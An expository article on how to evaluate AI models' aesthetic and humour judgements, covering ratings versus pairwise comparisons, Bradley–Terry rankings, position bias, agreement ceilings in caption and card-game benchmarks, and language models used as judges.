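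The same standard is hard to meet in questions about interpretation, because the most plausible alternative to a good reading is often another good reading. Suppose some listeners hear sensuality in a quiet vocal and others hear detachment. If sensuality is the right answer, the designer has to mark detachment wrong, which is unfair, or replace it with something like "loudness", which makes the question trivial. The same problem arises with the giant mugs cartoon. If the explanation about milk is the right answer, the one about politeness can't be a distractor, and the designer has to fall back on the one about a craving for beef.

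HumMusQA's question writers were told to give each question exactly one clear answer, and its reviewers flagged questions as faulty if they were "too subjective". This is sensible for a test of hearing, but it means that three experts ended up agreeing on the few interpretive questions left in the benchmark. Those questions therefore can't show how a model handles a passage that supports two readings.

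A designer could keep both readings by including more than one answer in the key. The numerator of the perceptual index would then be the probability that a text-only model gives to the unreasonable options. With two reasonable options out of four, an uninformed model would have an index of 0.5 instead of 0.75. People who have heard the music would have to decide which options are reasonable, much as MuChoMusic's 222 listeners did when they ticked every answer they accepted.

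Evaluators could also ask the same question about two recordings of the same song. In one, the singer nearly whispers, and listeners accept both sensuality and detachment as answers. In the other, she belts it out, and they accept only power. The model gets credit only if it gives an accepted answer for both. Because the wording and options are identical, the model can't use them to tell which recording is playing, and random answers would succeed on only one pair in eight (0.5 × 0.25). A model that gives the same answer every time would fail every such pair, because no answer is accepted for both recordings.

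## Are comparisons better than ratings? Evidence from visual art and design

Researchers can test taste in pictures without writing answer options. They can ask people to rate each picture alone, for instance from 1 to 10, or use *pairwise comparison*, asking which of two pictures is better. For years they mostly used ratings, and in computer science "image aesthetics assessment" usually meant predicting the average rating people would give a photograph.

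### What an average score hides

Naila Murray and colleagues published AVA, an influential dataset of rated photographs, in 2012. *AVA-Huggingface*, an online copy, lists how many people gave each photograph each score from 1 to 10. One photograph averages 5.87 from 324 votes and another averages 5.93 from 187, so a system that predicts averages would treat them as almost equal. But 5% of voters gave the first photograph a 10, compared with 1% for the second. A gallery that wanted a picture some visitors would love should probably choose the first.

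Average ratings became popular because they are convenient. A person can rate a new photograph without seeing any others, whereas comparing every pair in a set of 1,000 photographs would take 499,500 comparisons. An average rating is also a single number, which a model can learn to predict and a program can sort by.

An average also mixes people's opinions with their habits in using the scale. Suppose three viewers rate two pictures from 1 to 5:

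| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 |
| Cleo | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Ana and Ben prefer picture A, but picture B has the higher average because Cleo uses the whole scale. That average is appropriate if Cleo feels more strongly than the others but misleading if Cleo just likes extreme numbers, and the scores don't show which is true.

Even experts seem to differ a great deal in how they use a rating scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One specialist gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another in 81%. They didn't all rate the same paintings, which may explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

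### Two experiments on the format

If people's habits in using a rating scale distort their scores, those scores should sometimes conflict with their direct comparisons. Feng, Li and colleagues tested this with eight experts before building their benchmark (*Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, 2026). The rankings implied by the experts' scores were a poor match for their direct comparisons. The experts also agreed substantially more about which images were best and worst when they ranked the images directly than when they scored them.

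Differences in taste can't explain the mismatch, because each expert's scores were checked against that expert's own comparisons. At least one of the two formats must therefore be a poor record of what the experts thought. The higher agreement on comparisons suggests, but doesn't prove, that ratings are the worse record. Seeing two pictures side by side may draw everyone's attention to the most obvious difference, such as sharpness, and people could then agree more because they are judging mainly that difference.

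In Zhao and colleagues' PPaint experiment, five specialists judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, five judged 50 landscapes and five judged 50 figure paintings. Each specialist first scored every painting in their set from 1 to 5 for brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception (roughly, its mood and imaginative idea) and overall quality. After a two-day break, each specialist compared 612 pairs of paintings from the same set on each criterion, with ties allowed.

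| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation between two experts | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Good, middling and poor painting put in the right order | 92% | 86% |
| All five experts give the same verdict on a pair | 42% | 29% |
| Total time for all 15 experts | 108 hours | 7 hours |

(For the third row, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs.)

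Comparisons produced more agreement than ratings on nearly every criterion. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, which makes sense if vaguer criteria are harder to score on a numerical scale.

But the experiment probably exaggerates the advantage. Everyone rated the paintings before comparing them, so they knew the paintings better by the comparison phase. They also made far more judgements in that phase. Zhao and colleagues say they controlled for this by looking at the same number of pairs under both formats, but the 612 pairs derived from ratings still rest on only 50 scores. A careless score therefore affects about 24 pairs, rather than the single pair affected by a careless comparison.

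Ratings also look better once time is considered. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average of *k* people's judgements is from the correlation *r* between two of them:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For two experts who rate paintings, this gives 2 × 0.62 / 1.62, or 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.74 for one expert who compares them. Rating took each expert about half an hour, and comparing took about seven hours. An evaluation designer who can find more experts should therefore have them rate. If experts are scarce, comparisons give more reliable results per expert, and 612 comparisons may be more than necessary. When Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge all 1,225 possible pairs in each category, rankings based on a sample of its verdicts had mostly stopped improving well before the sample reached 612.

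Ratings are also useful because comparing flower paintings only with one another doesn't show whether the best is excellent or just better than 49 poor ones, or whether it is as good as the best landscape. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to order the paintings and the ratings to set the scale. For each category and criterion, they fixed the scale using the three to six paintings that experts had rated most consistently, at scores of about 2, 3 and 4. Two ways of calculating the combined scores gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.995. The rankings therefore depend little on which of the two is used, but both used the same verdicts, so their agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

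Language models can also do better with comparisons. When Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, rated paintings directly, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the combined scores. The correlation rose to 0.64 when the model compared the paintings in pairs and a program turned its choices into a ranking. Among larger models that rated directly, the correlation was 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.53 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Individual experts' rankings had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 with their panel's ranking, but each expert was part of the panel, which raises those figures. These results date from May 2026.

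### Naming the best and worst image

Feng and colleagues' benchmark contains 400 tasks and 1,195 images of fine art, photography and illustration. Each task shows a set of images with similar subjects and asks which is best and which is worst. The answer key is the consensus of ten experts who judged each set independently, so it has the usual limits of expert agreement. ACTION, a research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that the project collected more than 13,000 expert judgements.

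A model gets credit for a task only if it identifies both images correctly in each of three different orders. The best of the 20 general models and six specialised scoring models succeeded in 26.5% of tasks, while human experts scored 68.9%. According to a summary of an article by Feng and colleagues, the best model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and models performed worst on illustration and became less reliable as the sets grew larger.

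The sets average three images. With three images, a guess has a one in three chance of naming the best and then a one in two chance of naming the worst, or one in six overall. The chance of succeeding in all three orders depends on whether the model guesses afresh each time:

| Images in the set | Guesses afresh in each order | Picks the same images in every order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
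| 3 | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 8.3% |

The best model's 26.5% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing afresh each time, but much closer to the 16.7% that a model with consistent preferences unrelated to the experts' would get on sets of three. The score depends on both consistency and agreement with the experts, so a low score doesn't show which is missing.

Requiring models to be right in all three orders also complicates the comparison with people. Feng and colleagues' abstract applies this rule to the models but doesn't say whether the experts had to meet it. If the experts saw each set only once, the 42-point gap is too large, because a model must be right at least as often in a single order as in all three. If successes in the three orders were independent, a model that scored 26.5% would be right 64% of the time in any one of them. The true figure is probably lower, since some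 sets are easier than others. Experts would also lose points on a repeated test, as the specialists in PPaint gave the same verdict on only 78% to 93% of the pairs they saw twice.

No scores for models released after May 2026 seem to be public. BakeLab, the research group behind the benchmark, last updated its dataset that month. The 26.5% figure is probably out of date, because Hu and colleagues found in August that newer models were better than older ones from the same family at judging whether an image suits a purpose. That is a different task, though, because a model can correctly reject a photograph for a funeral and still fail to pick the strongest of three good ones.

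Models can also learn to match the experts from fairly few examples. Feng and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters on 2,000 expert judgements, and it was nearly as accurate as an open model 11 times its size. It might not do as well with a different panel of experts.

### Turning comparisons into a scale

A list of verdicts on pairs is not yet a ranking. The usual way to produce one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength *s* and assumes that

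P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, A is three times as strong as B. If B also beats C in 75% of comparisons, the strengths are 9, 3 and 1, and the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Designers therefore don't need verdicts on every pair. A program looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Elo, the chess rating system that Zhao and colleagues used for their main rankings, has the same kind of formula but updates the strengths after each verdict.

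Multiplying every strength by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, so the strengths show how items compare with one another but not whether any of them is good.

The model also assumes that one order fits everybody, apart from random variation. Suppose three viewers look at three pictures and have these preferences:

| | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
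| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Each picture wins three of its six comparisons, so the best-fitting strengths are equal, and the model predicts that every pair will split viewers 50/50. Each viewer has a definite order, and no two agree on a favourite, but the published ranking would be a three-way tie, the same result as if none of them could tell the pictures apart.

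Average ratings would hide this disagreement too. If each viewer gave 5 to their favourite, 3 to the next picture and 1 to the last, every picture would average 3. Publishing each person's judgements alongside the ranking would reveal the disagreement in either case.

### How often majority preferences run in a circle

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a dataset that makes it possible to count such circles. It is unrelated to Anthropic's benchmark of research proposals, which has the same name. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, judged posters, logos, social media posts and other designs. Four image generators each made a design for every request, and the designers compared these in pairs, covering every possible pair. They chose the better design on each of nine criteria, including typography, colour harmony and whether the colours matched the request,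 and could not declare a tie.

The majority's preferences formed a cycle (for example, A over B, B over C and C over A) on between 6% and 15% of requests, depending on the criterion. Random rankings would produce a cycle on about 21%. Cycles seem to come mainly from combining different people's preferences, because individuals rarely have cyclic preferences themselves. In PPaint, each expert's preferences formed a cycle in at most 4.5% of sets of three paintings.

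Zhu and colleagues argue that the low rates rule out opposing camps among the designers and point to a weak order that they all share. This doesn't follow, because camps can exist without producing circles. If four designers rank the designs A, B, C, D and the fifth ranks them in reverse, the majority always agrees with the four, so no circle can appear. The average rank correlation between pairs of designers is then 0.2, about what Zhu and colleagues found for the criteria with the most agreement. Each of their groups did include one designer who disagreed with the others on most criteria, and a Bradley–Terry ranking would treat that designer's taste as noise.

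### Verdicts that stay in the same place

Comparing pictures side by side allows position bias, where a judge favours a picture because of where it appears. Rating one picture at a time avoids this bias, which can be severe in language models. Zhu and colleagues showed six open models every pair of designs twice, swapping the images the second time. Gemma 3 27B chose the same position both times, and therefore a different design, in 44% of pairs. Kimi-VL-A3B did so in 87%, and the other four models fell between them.

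When the two designs swap places, a model choosing at random would stay with the same slot in half the pairs. Gemma's 44% is therefore not clear evidence of position bias, but it does show that Gemma often had no stable preference between the designs. Kimi's 87% is hard to explain without position bias. People may have this bias too. Every expert in PPaint chose the painting labelled A more often than the one labelled B, in up to 70% of pairs, but the better painting may have been labelled A more often.

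Zhu and colleagues counted a verdict as half right if it changed when the images were swapped, so a model that always chose by position would score 50%. The six models agreed with the majority of designers on 51% to 54% of pairs. Having less position bias didn't help much. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL chose the same position after the swap in 78% of its verdicts, compared with 46% for the 32-billion-parameter version, but agreement with the designers barely changed, from 53.0% to 53.6%. HPSv2.1 is a specialised program trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of generated images. It scores each image separately, so it has no position bias, and it reached 54%.

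These scores look worse than they are beside the 74% that Zhu and colleagues give for a single designer. That figure counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority, and on this measure five people tossing coins would score 69%. A fairer test is how often one designer agrees with the majority of the other four, with half credit when those four are evenly divided. The answer depends on how the panel voted:

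| Votes of the five designers | Share of pairs | One designer's score against the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 36% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 47% | 30% |

The weighted average is about 60%, so the models were roughly 6 to 9 points behind a designer, not 20. A small program that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices reached 61%, so it predicted the panel about as well as a fellow designer would. All six general models were open and fairly small, and the leading closed models might do better. But order affects stronger models too. On a general test of position bias in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), the best of 27 models in April changed 19.8% of its verdicts when the order changed.

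### Which problems comparisons solve

Comparisons solve the problem of scale habits, because Ana and Cleo can agree that one picture is better without agreeing on what a 4 means. They also reveal small differences that coarse scores miss. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared the two approaches outside the arts, found that when people scored two outputs on one rubric criterion, they gave both the same score about three-quarters of the time.

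Comparisons don't settle who should judge or what "better" means. If one designer cares most about legibility and another about mood, they will disagree whether they rate designs or compare them. Easy pairs, such as those in TasteBench, also provide little information. When two works are close in quality, an unrelated feature can decide which one people choose. To check for a suspected preference for longer texts, *JudgmentBench* had annotators judge 300 further pairs after reversing which text was longer. A benchmark for pictures could similarly reverse which picture is brighter or more detailed.

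Winning comparisons also cannot show that work is good enough to use. Deng and colleagues found that some models won almost 80% of their web design comparisons with other models, but their pages scored only between 2.78 and 3.18 out of 5 on a scale calibrated to human ratings.

One way to test for an acceptable standard without a numerical scale is to ask about a specific fault in a single design. An, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, altered professional designs by moving elements or changing fonts and colours. Because some changes, such as a slightly larger heading, may do no harm, several people checked each altered design, and the majority decided whether it had a fault. The models then had to say whether the fault was present and, if so, where.

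An evaluation designer who wants both a ranking and an absolute standard can have experts rate every picture first and then compare only pairs with similar scores, because a picture that averages 4.5 will rarely lose to one that averages 1.5. In PPaint, rating all 150 paintings took only about 7 of the 115 hours. Both people and models should see each pair in both orders at least some of the time.

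## How much do people agree on what is funny, and what ceiling does that set?

People often disagree even when they compare two works side by side. In Zhu and colleagues' study, five designers split three to two on 47% of pairs, and on those pairs even a perfect model would have disagreed with two of them. Every benchmark that scores models against human preferences has a similar limit. *The New Yorker*'s caption contest has produced hundreds of millions of ratings, which makes humour a good subject for estimating that limit.

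### Matching, ranking and explaining captions

Hessel and colleagues drew their matching, ranking and explanation tasks from 704 of the contest's cartoons. Only matching has a right answer. They scored ranking separately against readers' votes and the editors' choices.

| | Matching, five options | Ranking, readers' votes | Ranking, editors' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
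| Model that saw only the captions | 19.4% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4 (May 2023) | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| Three people | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

GPT-4 worked from written descriptions, while the three people saw the drawings. Two of the three were authors of the paper.

The model that saw only the captions did no better than guessing on matching, so the wording of the options did not help it identify the right one. But it did as well as the people at predicting the editors' choices. Finalists apparently differ from other entries in their wording, and a model can learn the difference without knowing what the cartoon shows. GPT-3, with extra training, reached 69.8% on the editors' choices, five points above the people. Hessel and colleagues therefore warn that "human performance is not an upper bound" on matching and ranking.

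Human scores also depend heavily on who takes the test. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, 21 non-experts scored 53% on matching, compared with 94% for the three people Hessel and colleagues tested. Each caption belonged to exactly one cartoon, so the ceiling on matching is close to 100% even when people score much lower.

For the third task, readers preferred explanations written by an author of the paper to GPT-4's 68% of the time. They agreed only weakly about which was better, at 0.21 on a chance-corrected scale similar to alpha. When they compared GPT-4's explanations with GPT-3's, agreement rose to 0.86, because GPT-4's were nearly always better. Agreement depends on how much the two items differ in quality, so a figure for how much people agree about jokes means little without a description of the jokes.

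### Learning what the voters like

In *Humor in AI* (2024), Zhang, Jain and colleagues released 284 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 contests. Readers rate each caption as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). A program shows the more successful captions more often, so the top 5% receive an average of 821 ratings each and the bottom half about 85. The average rating is 1.21, and even the ten best captions in each contest average only 1.82.

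Zhang and colleagues took one caption from the top ten and one from ranks 1000 to 1009, and asked which was funnier. Paid online workers picked the higher-ranked caption 61% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 67% of the time. Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created the contest, compared groups of ten captions and picked the higher-ranked group 94% of the time. Groups should be easier for someone who knows what readers like, because surprising results for single captions average out, but the workers did no better with groups, at 58%. Mankoff co-wrote this paper and the three other caption papers discussed here, so the evidence about experts is not fully independent of the research.

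Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, raised accuracy on this kind of pair to 82.4%. They corrected the descriptions of 89 cartoons and had OpenAI's o1-preview explain both captions in each pair. They also told GPT-4o to answer as various people, including Mankoff. The best persona, a lawyer in her fifties, scored 76.5% on 200 pairs. Its high score was probably luck, because GPT-4o with all this help scored only 67.3% on the full test.

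The large improvement came from training GPT-4o on the voters' preferences in 5,580 pairs of captions. Accuracy reached 79.4% without the explanations and 82.4% with them. The trained model scored 63.2% on harder pairs, which paired captions ranked 30 to 39 with captions ranked 300 to 309.

Five experts, including Mankoff, averaged 78% on the easier pairs and 62% on the harder ones. Mankoff scored highest on the easier pairs, at 85%, so the paper's claim that the model outperformed the best expert is wrong. The tasks also differed, because the experts chose the caption *they* found funnier, while the model had learned to predict the voters. The model agreed with the voters about as often as the experts did, which is a narrower achievement than judging humour like an expert.

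On the harder pairs, two experts agreed with each other 68% of the time, but an expert agreed with the voters only 62% of the time. So on some pairs, most experts must have preferred the caption that the voters ranked lower. With only 50 pairs, the difference could be chance, but it fits the idea that cartoonists and editors share a taste that differs from the public's.

### Supervising the reasoning

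*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) describes a method for training a model's reasoning as well as its answers. The model first learns from captionists' discussions and guides to caption writing. It then studies worked examples that describe the scene, identify what is out of place and test which caption makes sense of it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, with a larger reward if the reasoning refers to important details in the drawing and follows captionists' advice on style.

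The largest version, with 72 billion parameters, scored 76.1% on Hessel and colleagues' ranking task, compared with 62.9% for OpenAI's o3 and 65.6% for the non-experts. On Zhou and colleagues' easier pairs it scored 62.6%, behind o3 at 69.1%, and on their harder pairs it scored 50.9%, no better than guessing. The 76.1% and the earlier 82.4% come from different tests, so they don't show which method is better.

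Rewarding the reasoning also had mixed results. In a smaller version, rewards for visual detail and style raised ranking accuracy from 58.0% to 64.4% but lowered matching accuracy from 60.7% to 59.7%.

An experienced captionist also did worse when the test changed, choosing correctly on every pair in Hessel and colleagues' task but matching the voters on only 60% of Zhou and colleagues' easier pairs and 40% of the harder ones. The captionist may have remembered some finalists. The paper's own explanation is that experts value originality and craft, while crowds prefer jokes that are easier to get.

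### How to calculate a ceiling

The ceiling, or best possible score, can be very low when each answer in the key is one person's choice. Suppose a player chooses the funniest of ten cards, and 20% of players would pick the most popular one. A model that knew exactly how players choose overall, but nothing about this particular player, could do no better than name the most popular card. It would be right only 20% of the time, which looks like a poor result.

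If 20% of players pick the most popular of ten cards, a model that always picks that card will match a random player 20% of the time. Another human player would usually do worse. If the other nine cards share the remaining 80% equally, two random players pick the same card about 11% of the time (0.2² + 9 × 0.0889²). A model that scored 15% would therefore match players more often than they match one another. Agreement between people is not the ceiling, although researchers often treat it as one.

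The ceiling also depends on who supplies the answer key. Here are invented ratings for two captions, chosen to be roughly in line with the contest averages:

| | Unfunny | Somewhat funny | Funny | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top caption | 45% | 28% | 27% | 1.82 |
| Lower-ranked caption | 76% | 18% | 6% | 1.30 |

If a reader's two ratings are independent, the reader will rate the top caption higher 47% of the time, the other caption higher 12%, and both the same 41%. With ties broken by a coin toss, 67% of readers would pick the top caption. A model that always picked it would reach the ceiling for this pair, which is 100% agreement with the voters' average and 67% agreement with a single reader.

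With hundreds of ratings, sampling error is unlikely to reverse the order of a top-ten caption and one ranked 1,000th, so the ceiling on Zhou and colleagues' easier pairs is probably close to 100%. The experts' 78% is how often their taste matched the voters', not the highest score possible.

Measuring the ceiling directly takes many raters per item. Two raters per item are enough to put limits on it. If two random players pick the same card at rate *A*, and each hand has *m* cards, then

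A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √((m − 1)(mA − 1))) / m

The lower limit holds because naming the favourite always does at least as well as copying a random player. The ceiling reaches the upper limit when every hand has one favourite of the same strength and players divide evenly among the other cards. For hands of ten cards, the limits are:

| Two players pick the same card | Ceiling is at least | Ceiling is at most |
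|---|---|---|
| 11.1% | 11% | 20% |
| 12% | 12% | 23% |
| 15% | 15% | 31% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 52% |

### Five models play Cards Against Humanity

In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete a sentence with an often crude phrase from one of their cards. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, took 4,947 rounds that people had played online and asked five models to choose the funniest of the same ten cards. The models, tested from January to March 2026, were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order.

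The models picked the player's card in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with 10% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Always choosing the card that had won most often in other rounds, regardless of the sentence it had to complete, scored 19.11%. A predictor trained on 84,110 other rounds, which did use the sentence, scored 19.77%.

These results could mean that the models have a poor sense of what people find funny, or that nobody could score much higher. The trained predictor scored 19.77%, higher than all five models, so the ceiling is at least about that high. But the comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the predictor had seen thousands of players' choices, while the models had seen none and were asked to pick the funniest card rather than predict the player's choice.

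How far the models fell short depends on how often two players would make the same choice. Fettach and colleagues could not measure this, because only one person's choice was available for each round. The predictor's score implies that two players would agree at least 11% of the time. If they agree 12% of the time, the ceiling is at most 23%, and Claude's 18% is most of what is possible. If they agree 30% of the time, the ceiling is at least 30%, and every model is far below it. More rounds of the same kind would not help, because each would still have only one judgement. Fettach and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate model failure from the subjectivity of the task.

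### Do models share a sense of humour?

Pairs of models agreed in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any model agreed with the human players. Fettach and colleagues suggest that models have converged on a partly shared sense of humour that differs from people's. The data don't show that models' tastes are more alike than people's, because nobody knows how often two people would agree on these hands, and the figure could be 12% or 45%.

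Some of the overlap probably comes from the topics the models tend to choose. Bodily humour appeared in 31% to 40% of the cards that Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok chose, compared with 21% of the players' choices. GPT-5.2 chose fewer sexual jokes than the players did. All five models chose fewer cards about politics and identity than the players did, perhaps because of safety training, with political or social themes appearing in 6% to 8% of the models' choices and 14% of the players'.

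The models also had position bias. DeepSeek favoured the third card and Grok the last. The effect was clear but moderate, as Fettach and colleagues' statistics imply that no position received more than about 23% of DeepSeek's choices, compared with the 10% expected without bias. Position bias can't explain why the models agreed, though. The researchers reshuffled the cards between runs and compared one model's choice in the first run with another's in the second, so two models that both favoured the third position would usually have picked different cards.

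Card position and topic together, without the sentence to complete, predicted 17% of GPT-5.2's choices and 36% of Grok's. Models repeated their own choices 50% to 63% of the time. Predictions can be right more often than that, although Fettach and colleagues say they can't. For example, a model that picks one card 60% of the time and another 40% of the time repeats itself 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but always predicting the first card is right 60% of the time. As with human players, the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate.

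### Agreement about jokes of similar quality

Contest captions range from excellent to very poor, but developers who compare good models need to know whether people agree about jokes that are closer in quality. In *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), three people chose the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs, most of which contained two competent jokes by language models. All three agreed on 19 pairs (31.7%). If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on 25% on average, so this result is hard to distinguish from chance.

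The evaluators were likely to agree more than most people would. They were all master's students in computer science or AI, and Ajayi and Mitra chose them from 12 candidates partly because they agreed with one another.

When three people choose between two jokes, at least two always agree, so the 31.7% can be converted into an agreement rate for two people: 0.317 + 0.683/3, or 54%. The caption experts provide a comparison:

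| Pairs of jokes | Two people agree |
|---|---|
| Captions ranked 1 and 1000 | 77% |
| Captions ranked 30 and 300 | 68% |
| Jokes by language models in *HumorGen* | 54% |

The fall in agreement is not due only to the jokes being closer in quality, since the people and the jokes also differ. But it means a benchmark of good jokes may have a much lower ceiling than one that includes bad jokes. With two options and 54% agreement, the ceiling for matching one evaluator is between 54% and 65%, so a model that scored 60% might be doing as well as possible. These limits are very rough because they are based on only 60 pairs.

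*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), a leaderboard of models that write jokes, seems to report better agreement. Three people judged 90 pairs of jokes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.416, which Ajayi and Mitra describe as reliable enough to calibrate their automatic judges. But they calculated alpha from the names of the winning models, not from which of the two jokes each person chose.

That choice inflates alpha considerably. If all nine models won equally often, two labels drawn at random would name different models with probability 8/9, or 0.889. But each pair of jokes comes from only two models, so two people who chose by tossing coins would disagree only half the time. Their alpha would be 1 − 0.5/0.889, or 0.44. If only five models shared the wins equally, it would be 0.375. An alpha of 0.416 is therefore almost no evidence that the three people agreed.

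*HumorGen* probably has the same problem. It reports an alpha of 0.412 for the three evaluators and a judge model together, but the votes of the evaluators alone imply an alpha of only about 0.09 if the labels are the jokes the evaluators chose.

### Ceilings for predicted ratings

Some benchmarks ask a model to predict a joke's average rating and report the correlation between predicted and actual averages. This correlation has a ceiling too, because an average over a few raters would come out differently with other raters. If two people's ratings correlate at *r* and each joke has *k* ratings, the highest correlation a model can expect is

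ceiling = √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

The expression under the square root is the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average. Suppose two readers' ratings of captions correlate at 0.2:

| Ratings per caption | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 85 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.7 would be close to the highest achievable score on a benchmark with five ratings per caption, but mediocre on one with 85. A designer can estimate *r* by having at least two people rate each joke and correlating their ratings. The estimate depends on which jokes are included. Adding terrible jokes raises both *r* and the ceiling without making anyone better at judging good ones.

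### Noise or taste?

All these ceilings assume that a model has information only about how people in general respond. Any difference between two people's responses therefore counts as noise, even if it comes from long-held tastes. A model given information about a person's taste could score higher, by an amount that depends on how stable that taste is.

Suppose two random players agree on 15% of hands. In one version of the story, players choose largely according to mood, and someone who sees the same hand again picks the same card only 20% of the time. In the other, players have firm but different tastes and pick the same card 70% of the time. The limits for predicting a known player come from the same formula, with the repeat rate in place of the agreement rate:

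| | Choices depend on mood | Tastes are firm |
|---|---|---|
| Another player picks the same card | 15% | 15% |
| The same player picks it again | 20% | 70% |
| Ceiling for predicting an unknown player | 15–31% | 15–31% |
| Ceiling for predicting a known player | 20–40% | 70–83% |

If players' choices depend on mood, low scores are mostly unavoidable, and a benchmark should report how close a model comes to the ceiling. If their tastes are stable, low scores mean the benchmark has left out information the model needs, and it should supply some of each player's earlier choices. Neither the card data nor the average caption ratings can show which is true. The painting specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study repeated 78% to 93% of their own verdicts, which suggests fairly stable taste, but they were experts and were not judging jokes.

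People in a group can also share a taste, agreeing more with one another than with outsiders. The caption experts' agreement on the harder pairs may be an example of this. Fettach and colleagues compared 824 players by gender, race, politics and other characteristics, and found no clear sign that models matched some groups better than others. The groups' tastes could still differ, because a model can match two groups equally often even if they like different jokes.

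Having players judge the same hands again would separate these explanations, but a joke is less surprising the second time, and a player may remember the first choice and stick to it. Waiting several months would reduce the memory problem more than the loss of surprise. Researchers could instead test whether a player's past choices help predict their choices on new hands. If a predictor given those past choices does better than one given only the popularity of each card, the difference must come from stable taste. About half the rounds that Fettach and colleagues sampled carry a player's identifier, so this test could use existing data. A failure to do better would be only weak evidence against stable taste, since the predictor might just be bad at detecting what a player's favourite cards have in common.

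The missing agreement rate would be easy to measure, because each existing hand already has one player's choice. Researchers could show 1,000 of these hands to one new player each, drawn from the same website, and estimate how often two players agree, with a margin of about two percentage points. They could also show the hands to the original players again to see how often people repeat their own choices, and compare the two rates.

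## Can a language model replace the human judge?

With more human ratings, designers could measure the ceiling for a fixed set of cards or captions. Free-form answers are harder to evaluate because every new model writes different ones, and somebody has to grade them all. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) had nine models each write three critiques of every photograph in a set of 1,227, for a total of 33,129 texts. At two minutes a text, one person would need about 1,100 hours to grade them once. Designers therefore often use a language model as the judge, as HumorBench did with GPT-4o.

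### The case for judge models

The usual starting point is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which language models and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Strong language models agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, according to the summary in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026).

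Later studies also measured how often people agree with one another. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, model judges and experts marked whether answers met each item of a rubric. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.60 between OpenAI's o4-mini and the experts, and 0.59 between two experts. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had people label 100 stories for features such as genre, tone and whether the story followed its prompt. People agreed with one another on 91.6% of labels, and the model judge agreed with their combined verdict on 89.9%.

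A language model can even agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked five experts to compare each of ten pairs of research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed 58% of the time. By the formula used earlier for the card game, 58% agreement between experts choosing from two options puts the highest possible score between 58% and 70%, so GPT-5.5 was close to it. With only ten pairs, though, its true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

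### Critiques of 1,227 photographs

Ghiasvand and colleagues took their photographs from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers post a picture with a short description and ask for advice. For each picture, they kept the three critiques that other users rated highest. They tested eight open models with 7 to 397 billion parameters, plus GPT-5.5.

They first measured how closely the models' critiques resembled the human ones. They compared each model critique with all three human critiques and counted only the closest match, so a model wasn't penalised for agreeing with one critic over another. They compared each human critique with the other two in the same way. On a measure of shared topics, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.65 and the people scored 0.51. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the models resembled human critics more than human critics resembled one another.

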